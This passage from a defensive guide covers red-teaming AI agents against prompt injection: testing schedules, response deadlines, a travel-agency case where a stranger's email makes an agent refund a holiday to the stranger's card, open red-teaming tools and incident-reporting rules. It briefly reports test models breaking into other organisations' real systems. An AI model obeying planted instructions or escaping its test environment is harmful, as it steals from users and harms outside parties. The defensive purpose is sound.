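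The person who can stop a release needs some independence from the product, because every delay hurts whoever runs it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, suggests a similar separation. In its example, executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks and manage the response to serious incidents. Another executive monitors the risks and may not also run research or product development. A board committee oversees them all, though a small company can give that job to a single director.

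Before the tests begin, that executive should also write down which results would stop the launch. Once people have seen mixed results, like those in the invented retest of the calendar attack, they can find a reason to launch or to stop.

### When to test

| When | Developer that can retrain | Company building on another's model |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to code, instructions, tools or filters | Replays a fixed set of attacks and ordinary tasks | The same, on its own product |
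| Every night or week | Runs a longer adaptive search and sends new attacks to the trainers | Runs a longer search with an open tool |
| Before a release | Runs a full campaign on the bare model and the whole product, with outside testers | Runs a full campaign when it adds a tool or data source, or changes model |
| In production | Attacks its own test accounts, watches live traffic and pays for reports | Attacks its own test accounts, reads its logs and follows the supplier's notices |

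The test for each change has to be quick, which limits what it can detect. Suppose it replays 200 attacks, each with an independent 1% chance of working against the current product. On average, two will work. If the company blocks any change that lets six or more through, it will block 1.6% of harmless changes. With 20 changes a day, that is a false alarm about every three days.

The same test would detect a rise in the success rate to 5% about 94% of the time, but a rise to 2% only 21% of the time. Several small increases could therefore go undetected one after another. To detect them, the longer nightly or weekly run should compare the product with the last release, not with the previous day's version.

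The full campaign takes weeks. Under the Commission's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the tests it covers, and developers are to give testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI released a new version roughly every seven weeks between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6. At that pace, a four-week campaign has to start on an unfinished model, and the team then has to repeat at least the replays and a short adaptive search on the version that ships.

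Testing has to continue after release because the live product may differ from the test copy in its settings or connected tools. Test accounts let the company attack the real product without putting customer data at risk.

### How fast to respond

The EU and Californian rules described below set deadlines for reporting an incident but not for fixing one, so each company has to choose its own. These times are illustrative:

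| Severity | Example | Interim fix within | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Steals from many users, or copies itself | 4 hours, or switch the feature off | A special training run if practical |
| High | Steals one user's private data, or does something the user can't undo | 1 day | The next planned model |
| Medium | Does harm that the user can reverse | 1 week | The next planned model |
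| Low | Adds an irrelevant sentence to a summary | No deadline | The next planned model |

Severity should depend mainly on the harm and the number of people an attacker can reach, and much less on how often a single attempt works.

A company should measure its response time from when a report arrives. Staff may need 149 runs to reproduce an attack that works 2% of the time, so a company that waits for confirmation will start late on such reports. For a critical report, the person on duty should be able to switch off a tool without an executive's approval. If the report is wrong, the company will have lost only a few hours' use of a feature.

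A company that can't retrain the model follows the same deadlines for interim fixes. Its lasting fix is the supplier's next model, but only once it has passed the company's own tests. Until then the interim fix stays in place, possibly for months.

### When somebody else owns the model

Suppose a travel agency has built an AI agent on a closed model. The agent reads customers' emails, changes bookings and issues refunds. A stranger sends an email that causes it to refund a customer's holiday to the stranger's card.

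The agency should start with permissions. If its payment software sends refunds only to the card that paid, no email can redirect the money, whichever model the agency uses. The stranger could still get a real customer's holiday cancelled, so the agency might require customers to confirm cancellations through their accounts. It should then add filters and extra instructions, which may stop attacks that the permissions allow, such as one that makes the agent quote a false price.

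A travel agency can set far stricter limits on its refund agent than OpenAI, its supplier, can set on a general assistant. OpenAI can't forbid the assistant from sending money to new recipients, because some users need that. The refund agent never needs to, so the agency can forbid it without losing any useful work.

Switching to a more robust model may also help. Published rankings are only a starting point because they change with the attack surface and the attacker, so the agency should test its shortlisted models inside its own product, with its own tools and emails, and count completed bookings as well as hijacks.

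The company should then pin the model version, if the supplier allows this, and repeat the tests before moving to a new one. It also needs to know whether the supplier passes some requests to a different model, as Anthropic's misuse classifiers can. Otherwise the model it tests may not be the one its customers use.

When the agency finds a new attack, it should send the supplier the full record of the run, the model version and the settings. The supplier can then train against the attack, which protects other customers too. Before running thousands of attacks, the agency should check the supplier's terms, since automated abuse monitoring might flag the tests as a real attack and suspend the agency's account.

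### Open tools for a small team

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 products using the makers' own documentation. Four of the free ones cover most of what a small team needs:

| Tool | Maker | What it tests | Latest release, as of 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI | A whole application or agent, automatically, whenever the code changes | 25 October 2026 |
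| garak | NVIDIA | A model, by scanning it for jailbreaks, injection and data leaks | 16 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Whatever the team scripts in Python, including attacks over several turns | 4 September 2026 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | How well agents and their defences cope with injections planted in simulated tasks | 27 October 2025 |

The travel agency would probably start with Promptfoo, because it needs to test its product and not just the model underneath. It could use garak to screen candidate models and PyRIT if it has a security engineer with time to write attacks. AgentDojo is most useful for comparing defences before building one. AgentDojo's fixed attack is too weak to show that a defence is secure, so the team should also run an adaptive attacker in the same scenarios.

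Agent Security Index compared the tools by their features and didn't test them, so its comparison can't show which tool finds the most attacks. It recommends checking whether a tool can attack the real application, plant injections in documents and web pages, and run on every release. A tool that only sends hostile messages through a chat box would miss the email used to rob the travel agency.

The free edition of Promptfoo allows 10,000 probes a month. If each attack counts as one probe, running 200 attacks on every code change would use up the allowance after 50 changes. A team that makes more changes than that in a month would have to pay, run fewer attacks per change or use another tool for part of the work.

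OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would acquire Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform businesses use to build and run agents. Both companies promised to keep developing the open-source version, and Promptfoo said the deal would give it access to research on the models. That could improve its tests. But a customer may now use OpenAI's tool to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's. Customers can inspect the tests because the code is open, and confirming a close result with another developer's tool would be sensible.

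### Keeping the attacker contained

A good automated attacker can also be used for real attacks, so OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. Any developer that trains such a model needs a policy on who may use it and where copies may be stored.

The protections that the Commission's code lists for unreleased models would also suit an attacker model, meaning one used to generate attacks for testing. The developer keeps a register of every device that holds a copy, encrypts those copies, lets only named people and approved software use them, and reviews that access at least every six months. A list of attacks that currently work on a product needs the same protection, because it is as useful to a criminal as the attacker model and more convenient. This applies even to a small team whose attacker model anyone can download.

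The tests also need isolation. A test agent should have fake accounts, fake money and a mail server that captures outgoing messages instead of delivering them. Otherwise a successful test attack could harm somebody, and an injection written to copy itself could spread beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in their cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' real systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

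Before a test starts, the team should check every route from the test environment to the internet, and somebody should watch the logs while it runs. Anthropic wants the same hardening and monitoring from the outside firms that build test environments. A company that hires testers should put those conditions in the contract.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model poses it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Recital 114* calls for the developer's staff or independent outsiders to test a model before it first goes on the market. The Commission could start enforcing these rules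 on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers can use the Commission's voluntary code to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Prompt injection isn't on the list. The code addresses jailbreaks more directly, because developers must test whether their safeguards hold up when somebody tries to get round them. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable or they have searched and found nobody qualified. A developer could probably meet all these requirements without testing its agent against prompt injection, such as malicious instructions in a stranger's email.

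*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't prescribe adversarial testing, but the largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summarise the results and how far outsiders took part. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's, according to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the act's 24-hour rule for emergencies.

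| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
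| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on incident reporting.

For prompt injection, reporting thresholds matter more than deadlines. Suppose an injection makes agents steal $50 million from their users, but nobody is hurt. The EU code would probably treat this as serious harm to property. California almost certainly wouldn't require a report, because its law counts financial damage only above $1 billion from a single incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes a real case, the Hugging Face break-in, which Californian officials said fell below the state's threshold but which OpenAI did report to the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law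 covered that incident but may not cover future ones.

A report under the EU code must eventually include a root cause analysis, covering the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, send a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the records for at least five years. Incident response teams therefore have to store full records of agents' runs before anything goes wrong. The Commission has published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

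American federal guidance does not cover prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, from preparing technical controls to notifying the government. It defines an incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take, which excludes cases where an agent obeys a planted email. Much of its advice is still useful for injection, including the advice to collect evidence, shut down the activity, and strengthen containment before restarting the agent.

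A stricter federal rule may follow. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force told developers in October to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

Most of these duties fall on the companies that develop the models, so they would not apply to the travel agency. But Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to be reported, as the European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance. This requirement may apply to a company that builds such a system on somebody else's model, so the company should check whether it applies and from what date. Ordinary privacy and data-breach laws may also apply when an injection exposes personal data.

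### Questions for a supplier

A supplier can truthfully call a product "red-teamed" after one afternoon with an old list of attacks. California prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban doesn't cover an exaggerated claim about an email assistant. Customers therefore have to ask for details:

1. Where did the hostile text appear? A test of typed messages says little about an agent that reads email.
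2. Did the attacker adapt to the finished product, and was it a different attacker from the one used in training?
3. How many attempts did it get per scenario, and what counted as a success?
4. How many ordinary tasks did the agent complete with the same safeguards on?
5. Will customers get those safeguards by default, and does the same model answer every request?
6. Who ran the tests, and may customers read the full report?
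7. How long did the last serious attack take to fix, from the first report to the release of the fix?
8. What could the agent still do if an injection worked tomorrow?
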